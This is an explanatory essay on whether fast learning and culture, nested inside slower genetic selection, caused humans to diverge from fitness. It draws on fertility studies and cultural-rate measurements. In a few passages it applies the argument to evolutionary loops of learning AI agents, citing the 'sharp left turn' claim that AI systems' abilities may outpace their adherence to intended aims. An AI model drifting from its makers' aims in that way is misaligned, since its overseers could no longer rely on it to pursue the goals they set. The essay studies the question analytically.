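# Does a fast inner loop predict divergence from fitness? Learning, culture and genetic selection in humans and artificial agents

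## Two nested loops and the claim about their speeds

Human behaviour changes through natural selection and learning, which run at very different speeds. In natural selection, people who carry certain genes leave more descendants than others, so the population's genes, and the bodies and brains they help build, change a little each generation. Learning can change behaviour within seconds and without any change in genes, as when a child touches a hot pan and then avoids it. Some writers hold that this difference in speed explains why humans no longer behave in ways that maximise their reproduction, and that the same could happen to artificial agents that learn while an evolutionary procedure selects among them.

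The outer loop selects among learners and changes what the next generation inherits. The inner loop, nested inside it, changes what an individual or a group does between two steps of the outer loop. For humans, genetic selection is the outer loop, and one step takes a generation, which Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, put at roughly two to three decades on average. In most animals, nearly everything the inner loop produces in that time is lost. As Pope (2023) explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the members of a generation learn throughout their lives, but their learning dies with them, and only a slightly altered balance of genes carries over.

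Culture prevents some of this loss by carrying some of what one generation learns to the next, so the inner loop no longer starts from nothing each time. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes the theorists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people acquire from others of their species through teaching, imitation and other social means. Tools are the standard example. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, even the simplest foraging societies depend on equipment that no individual could have invented alone. Many people improved it over many generations, and its users benefit without having to understand why it works.

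Cultural inheritance also works differently from genetic inheritance. A child receives a physical copy of its parents' genes and cannot choose them. A learner, as Waring and Wood describe it, watches what somebody does, works out how to do it, and has some choice about whom to watch. The person being copied may be a parent (vertical transmission), another member of the older generation (oblique transmission) or a contemporary (horizontal transmission). The time between learning something and passing it on can range from decades to seconds, so a joke can spread through a school in a morning.

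Biologists first studied this speed to explain human success. Richerson and Boyd argue that the capacity for culture evolved because culture can adjust to a changing environment faster than genes can. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, an account of later work by Waring and Wood, gives the example of eyeglasses and surgery, which correct poor eyesight that would otherwise be left to natural selection. Researchers have long disagreed about how far culture can depart from genetic interests. Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson concluded that selection keeps culture "on a leash", because culture could not, in the long run, subvert the genetic traits that make cultural learning possible. Boyd and Richerson's models do not assume this limit. *Not by Selection Alone*, a recent review of the field, describes genes and culture as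 separate but intertwined systems of inheritance whose joint effects are adaptive and occasionally maladaptive.

### Fitness, and why organisms do not calculate it

Fitness is the quantity the outer loop selects on. For genes, this means reproductive success, adjusted for relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same genes. The usual adjustment is inclusive fitness, introduced by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) explains it as the sum of the effects an organism's behaviour has on its own and others' reproductive success, each weighted by relatedness. Offspring that an organism owes to others' help are left out of its total and credited to the helpers in proportion to how closely they are related to it.

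Hamilton's rule states when a trait will spread by selection:

*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the cost to the individual with the trait, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* the relatedness between them. Full siblings have an *r* of one half. If a woman has one fewer child because she helps her sister, and the sister raises three more as a result, the sum is ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, and selection favours helping. If the sister raises only one more, the sum is −½, and selection opposes it. So a childless aunt may do a lot to spread her genes by helping her relatives raise children, and counting only a person's own children can understate her fitness. As Birch concedes to critics of the idea, this calculation requires that the effects of different individuals on one another add up, which is at best approximately true in real populations.

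Selection for fitness does not imply that organisms pursue fitness, though biologists have sometimes written as if it did. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, quote a suggestion by the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from applying a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides think this confuses a process with its product. Conception fixes an organism's genes, and the selection that shaped those genes happened earlier, unaffected by the conditions the organism would later meet. Selection can only retain mechanisms that worked in the past, and these go on producing useful behaviour to the extent that the present resembles the past in relevant ways. Selection today will shape later generations, but it cannot change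 organisms that are already alive.

In a stable environment the two views are hard to tell apart, since an animal that follows rules that worked in the past and an animal that calculates its fitness will do much the same things. Their behavior differs when the environment changes, and the taste for sugar is the usual example.

Sugar contains energy, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous, so an animal that liked sweetness would tend to eat well. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, give this as the general explanation for why sweetness is attractive. Nobody has to know this to like sweet tastes, and even newborn babies show by their faces that they enjoy them. Dogs like them too, and although this served their ancestors well, it now leads some dogs to drink antifreeze, which contains ethylene glycol, a sweet but toxic chemical. Reed and McDaniel note that ethylene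 glycol accounts for a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs.

Cats, by contrast, ignore sugar because they inherit a broken gene, not because any cat decided to give it up. In *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2005) examined the two genes that jointly produce the sweetness receptor in other mammals. In the cat, one of these genes lacks a stretch of 247 base pairs of DNA and no longer produces a working protein. They confirmed the deletion in six more domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah.

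On this view, organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that selection retained because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and organisms do what the mechanism prompts, whatever the results are now. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes the taste bud as a sensor attached to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, which makes the eater want more food like the food just eaten. The two loops are related in that genes set the standard for a good result and learning finds ways to meet it. For most of human history those ways led to ripe fruit and occasionally honey. In a modern town they lead to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors came across. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* explains cravings for fat and salt in the same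 way. Calorie-free sweeteners, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* points out, separate sweetness from energy entirely. Someone drinking diet cola gets the sweet taste without the energy that made sweetness worth seeking.

The inner objective is whatever the inner loop actually reinforces or copies. Sweetness is one example, and social standing may be another. Richerson and Boyd observe that a belief can spread because the people who hold it survive, but also because they become prominent and others imitate them. Prominent people may or may not have more descendants.

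None of this shows how much fitness anyone loses, because a person can execute an old adaptation in a new setting and still have as many children as she could have had. Fitness divergence is the shortfall between the fitness that behaviour achieves and the fitness that the same learners could achieve in the same environment. A pair of birds that raises one chick in a drought year has low fitness, but there is divergence only if the pair could have raised a second, for example by feeding another chick in the time it spent singing.

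### The same two loops in software

Programmers can build this arrangement on purpose. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each on some task, copies the high scorers with small random changes and discards the rest. This is an outer loop, and fitness here is the score that determines which programs get copied.

*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* defines fitness explicitly in code, whereas biologists have to estimate it from messy records of births and deaths. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In this system, a network's accuracy on a classification test determines its fertility *F*, and its share of the next generation's births, *f*, is its own fertility divided by the sum of everyone's. Copying sometimes produces a program that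 will not run, so each network also has a survival rate *V*, the probability that a given offspring works. In a population of *N* networks, the expected number of surviving offspring is *N* × *f* × *V*. For example, if a network has 1.5 times the average fertility and 80% of its offspring work, it has an expected 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 surviving offspring.

If the candidates can learn, there is an inner loop as well. An agent may adjust its own weights by trial and error between two selection steps. It may also learn in context, which means that something in its input or memory changes its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model, a neural network that generates text, can pick up an invented code from a few examples in the user's message and immediately start writing in it. Agents can then pass on what they learn by writing notes that other agents read, which gives them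 something like culture. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* combines inherited networks and social learning in a single simulation, on a deliberately simple task.

An artificial generation is the interval between two selection steps. Biology keeps the length of a human generation within fairly narrow limits, but a designer can select agents after every task or after a million tasks.

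Discussions of AI often use "outer loop" to mean gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights of one network to reduce its errors. The argument below is instead about outer loops that are evolutionary in the ordinary sense, with a population, copying and selection.

### The argument in four premises

The argument draws on dual-inheritance theory, which studies genes and culture as two interacting systems. Boyd and Richerson began to model this interaction in papers from 1976 and 1978. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* recounts that they thought it too early to accept the conflict between cultural and genetic evolution that the psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to AI in 2022, in essays that *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews. They used humanity's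 departure from genetic fitness to forecast that AI systems' abilities would outpace their adherence to their intended aims. Pope replied in 2023 that the human case had causes that AI training does not share, and others have disputed that reply.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans have diverged from genetic fitness.
2. Learning and culture change human behaviour much faster than selection changes human genes.
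3. This difference in speed caused the divergence.
4. Artificial evolutionary loops can have the same difference in speed, between agents that learn and share what they learn and the procedure that selects among them.

The conclusion is that a gap between behaviour and fitness could open in such a system within one artificial generation.

The first premise is that people show fitness divergence as defined above, meaning that they leave fewer descendants, with relatives weighted by relatedness, than they could in their actual circumstances. People usually cite contraception and falling birth rates as evidence.

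The second is a claim about the speed ratio, which is how much the inner loop changes behaviour in the time the outer loop takes for one step. This ratio can be calculated from the number of updates, the information gained or the change in some measurable trait, and the answers may differ enormously. For example, a person's brain makes a great many small adjustments as she learns to like coffee, but the only change in her behaviour is that she drinks it.

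Premise 3 makes the causal claim, and it could be false even if the first two premises were true. It can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, a large enough speed ratio produces divergence whatever the inner loop's objective. On the weaker reading, speed was one of the causes, but divergence also required some further condition, perhaps that the inner objective pointed away from fitness. Speed limits how far the inner loop can move in a given time, but where it ends up also depends on its objective. The choice of reading matters because premise 4 carries only the speed ratio over to artificial systems. The conclusion follows directly from the stronger reading, but the weaker one also requires evidence that the further condition holds among the agents.

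The phrase "within one generation" has no close human parallel. Human culture has changed over many rounds of genetic selection, each of which had at least some opportunity to respond to the changes. In an artificial loop, the first response comes at the first selection step, and the designer decides when that happens. If agents exchange notes once a minute and selection happens every thirty days, they will go through 43,200 rounds of exchange before the outer loop changes anything.

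## Have humans diverged from genetic fitness?

The usual evidence for divergence is the fall in birth rates. In the 1960s the average woman had around five children. By 2024 she had 2.2, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), although most of the world had become far richer. People who doubt that humans have diverged argue that a species with more than eight billion members is not failing to reproduce.

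These observations do not conflict, because they bear on different claims. At least four claims go under the name of divergence:

- People do not aim at fitness.
- Many populations have too few children to replace themselves.
- The human species is failing.
- Individuals leave fewer descendants than they could.

The argument about speeds needs the claim about individuals, which is also the hardest to check.

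### What people aim at

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) imagines offers that a true fitness maximiser would accept. In one, a person trades the enjoyment of scenery and art for a mental module that does by calculation whatever that enjoyment used to do for reproduction, such as leading people to settle where food was plentiful. If the change would put off potential mates, the offer includes an adjustment to compensate. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that people who refuse are weighing how many descendants are at stake. He also thinks that parents would still love their children if the children somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon.

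Soares is surely right that people do not aim at fitness, but a robin does not either, and it may still raise as many chicks as it could. He also holds that people regularly trade fitness away for other things they value. Thought experiments about motives cannot establish this second claim, because it is about results. He mentions one reason for caution, which is that if a small psychological change would greatly increase people's fitness, selection should already have made it. This assumes that selection has had time to adapt people to the present environment. Where nearly every child survives, wanting two more children might be such a change.

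### Births and replacement

A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to maintain its size in the long run. The United Nations finds fertility below that level in 55% of countries and areas, which hold more than two thirds of the world's people. Fertility is below one birth per woman in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

The same report projects that global fertility will fall to 2.1 births per woman in 2050. Most countries are already below replacement, and Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world as a whole probably is too. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) explains that they put the global replacement level nearer 2.20, because more children die in poor countries, and that the world's fertility is now roughly at that level.

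Replacement is a threshold for population growth, however, and is a poor measure of fitness. Wild animals that raise every offspring they can are still only at replacement if their population is constant. A couple with four children is well above replacement but might have been able to raise seven. Births can also fall by more than the number of children who reach adulthood. A woman who had six children, four of whom died in childhood, left as many adult offspring as a woman today who has two children and sees both grow up.

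Birth rates also don't simply reflect what people want. The United Nations notes that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they would like, while many women in high-fertility countries have pregnancies they wanted to avoid.

### Are small families a hidden fitness strategy?

According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), Daniel Vining observed in 1986 that in societies where birth rates were falling or had already fallen, high-status families did not turn their greater resources into more offspring. He presented this as a problem for sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection. It was awkward for them because richer people often have more children elsewhere. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* (2020) reviews many small-scale and subsistence societies with this pattern, and contrasts them with market economies,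 where the link often disappears or reverses.

Vining's pattern is common but has exceptions. In *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022), a study of Chilean women past childbearing age, those of higher social position had fewer children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, which compares brothers with one another, suggests the opposite. Men with the lowest scores on the cognitive test had 0.58 fewer children than average scorers, and men with the highest scores had 0.14 more. The gain for the highest scorers is small, and test scores are only a rough stand-in for status.

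If money limited family size, rich families should have more children than poor ones. Where they do not, they could presumably have had more. But having fewer children may still be good for parents' fitness if it lets them do more for each child. A farmer with enough land to set up two sons might leave more grandchildren by having two sons than by dividing the farm among six, none of whom could then afford to marry. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where quality means the offspring's own ability to reproduce. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) reported such a trade-off among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns, whose families they followed through church registers for three generations.

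Modern small families could be a version of the same strategy, in which parents spend heavily on one or two children, the children become rich, and the family eventually has more descendants as a result. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that the strategy has stopped working. He argued that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to weigh having children against them, because wealth and status used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects, but nearly all children survive anyway and few people are too poor to have any.

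Both accounts predict that children from small families will do better at school and earn more. They differ on whether those children leave more descendants, and for a long time hardly any researchers had the data to test this. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (2016), behavioural ecologists tended to assume that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, and many early studies of low fertility were theoretical exercises on whether having fewer children could increase fitness in the long run.

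### Four generations in Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the two accounts on people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They excluded people they could not trace and those who emigrated permanently before age 60, which left 13,672. They then used Swedish registers to find nearly all of these people's descendants born by the end of 2009. By then, essentially all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, and the first great-grandchildren were being born.

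Small families did help children to get ahead. Cohort members from families of one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and earned more. The educational benefit was largest for children of well-off parents, and some of it reached the cohort members' grandchildren.

However, the small families did not produce more descendants. Cohort members from large families were somewhat more likely to die early, but in later generations the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they had no more children.

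The researchers also estimated the long-term fitness of each cohort member. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children that descendant could expect to have, given age, sex and existing children, at the Swedish birth and death rates of 2009. They then multiplied the result by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member and added everything up:

estimated fitness = Σ (relatedness × expected future children)

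For example, a 25-year-old grandchild who can expect 1.6 more children adds ¼ × 1.6 = 0.4. A 65-year-old daughter adds nothing herself, since she will have no more children, but her children and grandchildren may.

This measure rose almost linearly with the number of children and did not level off even among the largest families. If limiting family size increased fitness, the measure would have peaked among people with a moderate number of children. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, so most had far fewer than would have maximised their fitness. The number of children alone accounted for 71% of the variation in estimated fitness.

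The cohort's children had 1.8 children each on average. At that rate, a person with four children would have 7.2 grandchildren and a person with two would have 3.6. For the smaller family to produce as many grandchildren, the two children would need to have 3.6 children each, double the average. Goodman and colleagues found no sign that children from small families had anywhere near that many.

People who have six children may be unusually healthy or have unusually helpful relatives, which could hide the drawbacks an ordinary couple would face with a family of that size. The straight line appeared among people from both better-off and poorer homes, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since people from the same kind of home differ in many other ways.

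The advantage that was supposed to produce more descendants faded with each generation. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among cohort members, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren. A gain in descendants might still appear after 2009, but it is hard to see how an advantage that is nearly gone after three generations could double anyone's descendants in the fifth.

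The cohort comes from one part of one country with a strong welfare state, where even poor children went to school and nearly all survived. Earlier studies of men in Albuquerque, American military personnel and German physicians had reached similar results, though they followed only one generation of offspring and used less representative samples. The finding probably holds for rich countries generally, but the evidence doesn't justify extending it to places where an extra child still endangers its siblings.

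Reviews mostly agree that modern low fertility reduces fitness. Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) sorts explanations by whether they treat low fertility as adaptive. Neither Kaplan's explanation nor the one based on contraception, which separates sex from reproduction, treats it that way. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025) still sets out both possibilities, that parents with few children are maximising their long-term reproductive success and that they would have more of it with larger families and less spent on each child. It is a broad survey, and the Uppsala data are a more direct test.

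People with few or no children could still gain genetic fitness by helping relatives. Goodman and colleagues counted only direct descendants, so a childless aunt who helped to raise her nieces scored zero. By Hamilton's rule, her genetic contribution is unchanged if her sister has two extra children for each one she forgoes. That may happen in particular families, but it cannot explain low fertility across a whole population, because the extra nieces and nephews would raise the average. The cohort's average of 1.7 already includes any children born because of such help.

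### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks all of this misses the point. "Alignment" is AI researchers' term for getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended. Cannell judges evolution by its results for the species. If an ordinary species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. There are perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, while the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) counts 8.2 billion people and expects about 10.3 billion by the mid-2080s. Cannell argues that it hardly matters, given numbers like these, that some individuals use condoms.

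The human species is plainly not failing, but selection within a species depends on relative shares, not total population size. Suppose a population doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in one generation, and a couple in it has two children. The couple made up 0.2% of the old population, and their children make up 0.1% of the new one, so their genes' share has halved.

A gene can even spread while it drives the species towards extinction. A commenter on Cannell's essay describes a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than everyone else, though each copy of it makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a share *p* of individuals carry the gene, that non-carriers leave 1 − 0.3*p* surviving offspring each, and that carriers leave 1.1 times as many. Carriers leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers at every value of *p*, so selection favours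 the gene until everyone has it. Each individual then leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 offspring, and the population shrinks by 23% a generation.

Cannell answers that a gene like this can destroy the groups that carry it, so selection between groups and species works against it. That may be true, but the commenter replies that far more selection happens within species than between them. Competition between species also has no bearing on whether a living person could have left more descendants. The irrelevance of population size is easier to see in software, where the programmer often fixes the number of agents in advance, so the population stays the same size however well or badly its members do.

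Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to break the link with reproduction, the fossil record should contain the ruins of other species whose intelligence stopped them from reproducing, and it contains none. But no other species seems to have developed anything like human technology, so there have been few chances for this to happen. Culture is a fast process, and for most of human history it seems to have increased human numbers by giving people farming and medicine. Cannell's population figures are better evidence for this. Any explanation that attributes divergence to speed also has to account for that long period of growth.

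In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace (2024) defends humanity's record by applying a broader standard than genetic fitness. She suggests that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including tools, ideas and rocks at the bottoms of mountains, and that humans may be on course to exist for a very long time and across a great deal of space. She grants that they may not be spreading their genes especially well. Her standard does not address whether humans have diverged from genetic fitness, and it is so broad that it is hard to say what besides extinction would violate it. One reply to her essay raises the same objection that Cannell met, that selection works on relative fitness and can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction.

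### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to the idea that humans have departed from something they were selected for. He imagines breeding moths for pale wings. Of 100 moths, he lets all 36 pale ones breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each copy of the pale variant of the gene leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two variants, and they only measure how strongly Sotala selected for pale wings, which were the target.

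In the same way, he argues, selection gave humans a mixture of desires, including for sex and for children, and they still act on all of them. Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala cites a cross-cultural survey of childhood which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children can work from an early age, have larger families. On this view, people who prefer small families today are responding to their circumstances, as people did in the past.

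Sotala makes a good case against the idea that evolution set humans a goal and humans abandoned it. But fitness can still be a measure of how well a behaviour spreads the genes of those who engage in it, and fitness in this sense can fall even though their desires have not changed. In the discussion below his essay, Sotala accepts that people can keep the same drives while the effects on fitness change. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely detached from what selection favoured.

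The forager cases also show that limiting how many children one raises is not, by itself, evidence of divergence from fitness. A mother who walks all day and can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by not keeping a second baby born too soon after the first. If so, her decision does not reduce her fitness, however terrible it is. In Uppsala, where nearly every child survived, couples who stopped at two did have fewer descendants as a result.

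### Divergence as a shortfall

Fitness divergence, as defined earlier, means that individuals leave fewer descendants than they could. The definition does not depend on what they want or on the size of the population.

The comparison changes one person's behaviour and holds everyone else's fixed. If every Swedish couple had doubled its family at once, schools and housing would have come under strain, and no couple's share of the gene pool would have grown. The comparison also needs a limit on what a person could have achieved. A commenter in *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF* remarks that real fitness maximisers would use a suitable reproductive technology to try to have hundreds of thousands of children each. Every human has fallen short of that standard, so divergence measured against it would not distinguish a modern Swede from a forager. It is more useful to compare a person with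 what others in similar circumstances manage, such as the larger families in the same Uppsala cohort.

By this standard, the first premise is true of that cohort and probably of most people in rich countries today. Goodman and colleagues found that long-term fitness rose in a straight line with number of children, which shows that most people had fewer children than would have been best for their fitness, but not how many fewer. Their data also don't show whether selection will eventually close the gap by favouring people who want more children, which depends on how quickly genes can respond.

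## How much faster are learning and culture than genetic selection?

Estimates of how much faster culture changes than genes range from no faster to 100,000 times faster. Most of this range arises because people measured different things, including adjustments in the brain, the size of arrowheads and the sound of pop songs. Premise 2 is only that the difference is large. To judge what a difference in speed could explain, we need a number that describes changes in behaviour.

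### Counting updates

The largest estimate comes from Pope, who concludes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that a person's brain makes two updates, or small learning adjustments, per second. That amounts to over 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If one part in 10,000 outlives the learner as culture, the equivalent of more than 120,000 updates remains from each generation, compared with one update by natural selection.

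Pope means this estimate to be conservative, because he thinks a single brain update probably gathers more information than a generation of selection does. But the ratio is proportional to the share of learning that persists, which nobody has measured. If one part in a million persists, the ratio falls to about 1,260, and at one part in a billion it is close to 1. The share is also hard to define, because most of what people learn is already part of their culture. For example, millions of children in every generation learn the same language and barely change it.

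Even a correct count of updates would not show how much behaviour had changed, because updates can cancel out. If each update were a step of fixed length along a line, 1.26 billion updates in the same direction would move behaviour 1.26 billion steps from its starting point. If each step were equally likely to go forwards or backwards, the typical distance would be the square root of that number, or about 35,500 steps.

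The other side of the ratio has a similar problem, because Pope counts a generation of selection as one update when it can shift the frequencies of many gene variants at once. His figure may still be good enough for his purpose of explaining why human abilities grew so suddenly once learning could accumulate, but it is a poor guide to how much people's behaviour can change in a generation.

### Arrowheads and animal bodies

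Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured changes in traits instead. He collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, such as changes in the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out laboratory animals and populations that people had disturbed.

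His unit was the darwin, which expresses proportional change per million years:

rate = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the beginning and end, and Δ*t* is the interval in millions of years. Perreault ignored the sign, so shrinking counts the same as growing. If arrowheads lengthen from 40 to 44 millimetres over a century, the logarithm of 44/40 is 0.095, and dividing by 0.0001 gives about 950 darwins. Because darwins measure proportional change, we can use them to compare how fast arrowheads and jawbones change.

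The cultural rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the animal rates 3,187, but these averages are misleading because both kinds of rate shrink as the interval gets longer. One reason is that changes reverse. If pots thicken from 6 to 7 millimetres in fifty years and then thin to 6 again in the next fifty, each half-century shows rapid change but the full century shows none. Another reason is that most traits have limits. A pot that kept thickening would eventually be too heavy to lift, so the change levels off and the rate falls as the interval grows. Archaeologists can usually compare older objects only over longer intervals, which by itself makes recent culture look faster than ancient culture.

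Perreault dealt with this by fitting a line to each set of rates, so that he could compare them over equal intervals. His estimates give:

Culture: ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 ln(Δ*t*)

Animals: ln(rate) = −1.38 − 0.793 ln(Δ*t*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, 3.09 + 0.194 ln(Δ*t*). Over one year, Δ*t* is 0.000001 and its logarithm is −13.8, so culture changes about 1.5 times faster. Over a thousand years it changes 5.7 times faster. In that time a typical dimension of an artefact changes by 42% and a typical animal trait by 6%. The two rates are equal over an interval of about a month.

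The speed ratio has to compare rates per generation, because many of the animals breed within months and humans do not. A ratio of 1.5 or 6 seems far too small to support premise 2, but it does not account for this difference. Suppose that a pot and a snail both change by 6% in 20 years, and that snails breed once a year. The snails needed 20 generations, so at the same pace per generation a species that breeds every 20 years would have changed by only about 0.3%.

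Perreault recalculated the rates this way, assuming 20 years for a human generation. He dropped the fossils because their generation times are not well known, which left 283 animal rates. He reports that culture was faster over every interval but does not give the factor. In his new regression, the logarithm of the ratio is 3.91 + 0.026 ln(Δ*t*), which makes culture about 35 times faster for rates measured over one year and about 42 times faster for rates measured over a thousand.

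These figures are rough, and "a few dozen times faster" is about as precise as the data allow. In Perreault's table, the coefficient of 0.026 has a standard error of 0.15, nearly six times its size, and a P-value below 0.001. The standard error and the P-value cannot both be right. The factor also grows in proportion to the assumed length of a human generation, so assuming 30 years instead of 20 would give factors of about 52 and 63.

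The true factor could well be higher. When one style of pottery abruptly replaces another, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or other people moved in. Perreault used only series that seemed continuous, and so probably missed some of the fastest changes. Measurements of an artifact's size also miss its replacement by something new, as when hunters exchange bows for guns. Some of the short-term change in animals may come from better or worse conditions during growth, in which case their genes changed more slowly than their bodies.

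Culture can also be very stable. Perreault notes that Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and that hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used small stone blades for about 3,000 years. He also warns that tools may not be representative of social norms or institutions. His data do not cover norms about family size, which bear more directly on fitness than pottery does.

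### Pop songs and snails

Songs, cars, novels and clinical articles have changed at about the same pace as some wild animals, according to a study led by Ben Lambert and reported in Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. The researchers analysed 17,094 songs from the American charts of 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890 and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked features such as loud guitars, engine power and how much novelists wrote about the English aristocracy, and compared the changes with long-term records of wild animals, including Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail.

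This is less surprising than it sounds, because these animals evolve quickly. Biologists had studied them for decades in the hope of seeing evolution happen, and Lambert's team thought their rate of evolution was close to the upper limit for natural populations.

The choice of unit also matters. Cosmos' *Modern culture isn’t evolving that quickly* explains that the team measured change in haldanes, or standard deviations per generation. If the average car gets 10 centimetres longer, the change is 0.2 standard deviations when the standard deviation of car lengths is 50 centimetres, but 0.5 when it is 20 centimetres. A culture with great variety at any one time will therefore seem to change slowly in haldanes, but its variety doesn't affect the rate in darwins.

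Perreault objected to the comparison. He told Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals have generations of about a year, and that the relevant question is how fast they would evolve if they lived as long as humans. Armand Leroi, one of Lambert's co-authors, agreed that even the slowest of the cultural products changed faster than human biology. He defended the comparison by arguing that songs have short generations too, since it takes about a year for one song to inspire another and for the new song to be written and released. Leroi's comparison is reasonable for asking whether songs and snails evolve in similar ways, but Premise 2 is about people. If songs change about as fast as snails that breed every year, they change much faster than humans, who breed every 25 years.

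Lambert's team left out computers and mobile phones because it had no suitable data, though Leroi expects that they would have changed very fast. The results for the products it did study show that many changes can add up to little lasting change. ZME Science reports that about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average. Leroi's example is guitar rock, which becomes fashionable, then people tire of it, and later it sounds fresh again.

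Album charts look quite different when measured by turnover instead of musical features. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that for most of that period a number-one album took more than a month to reach the top, whereas now an album either debuts at number one or never gets there. The number of albums reaching the top rose from roughly a dozen a year to about 40. Listeners are going through albums faster, but that does not mean the music is growing more different from earlier music.

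*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* (Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita, 2018) simulates speakers who inherit an ability for language. Each successful conversation pulls the language towards the abilities of the people using it. Language usually changed faster than genes over short intervals but tended to change slowly over long ones, so genes could keep up. In real artefacts, by contrast, Perreault found that culture's lead widened with time. The results probably differ because the simulated language is tied to what its speakers inherit, whereas the width of an arrowhead has no similar tie to anyone's genes.

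### How fast human genes are changing

The comparisons so far use animals as a stand-in for human genetic change, but researchers can now estimate selection in living people. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 polygenic scores for each of 409,629 British people of European descent. A polygenic score roughly predicts a trait, such as body weight or years of education, by adding up the trait's small statistical associations with many gene variants, here about 1.3 million.

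Selection was measured by dividing each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year, then testing whether the result rose or fell with each score. The slope of this relationship also predicts the genetic change. If people one standard deviation above average on a score have 3% fewer children than average, the next generation's average score should be 0.03 standard deviations lower.

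Of the 33 genetic scores, 23 showed significant selection. People with scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children. The volunteers were not typical of the population, and correcting for this made the effects 48% larger on average, but they were still small. Over 30 years of births, roughly one generation, the averages of several scores moved by about 0.05 standard deviations. That is about half the 0.1 standard deviations per generation often given as a limit on sustained genetic change. Selection may not explain all of this movement, since emigration or changes in who volunteered could also have caused it.

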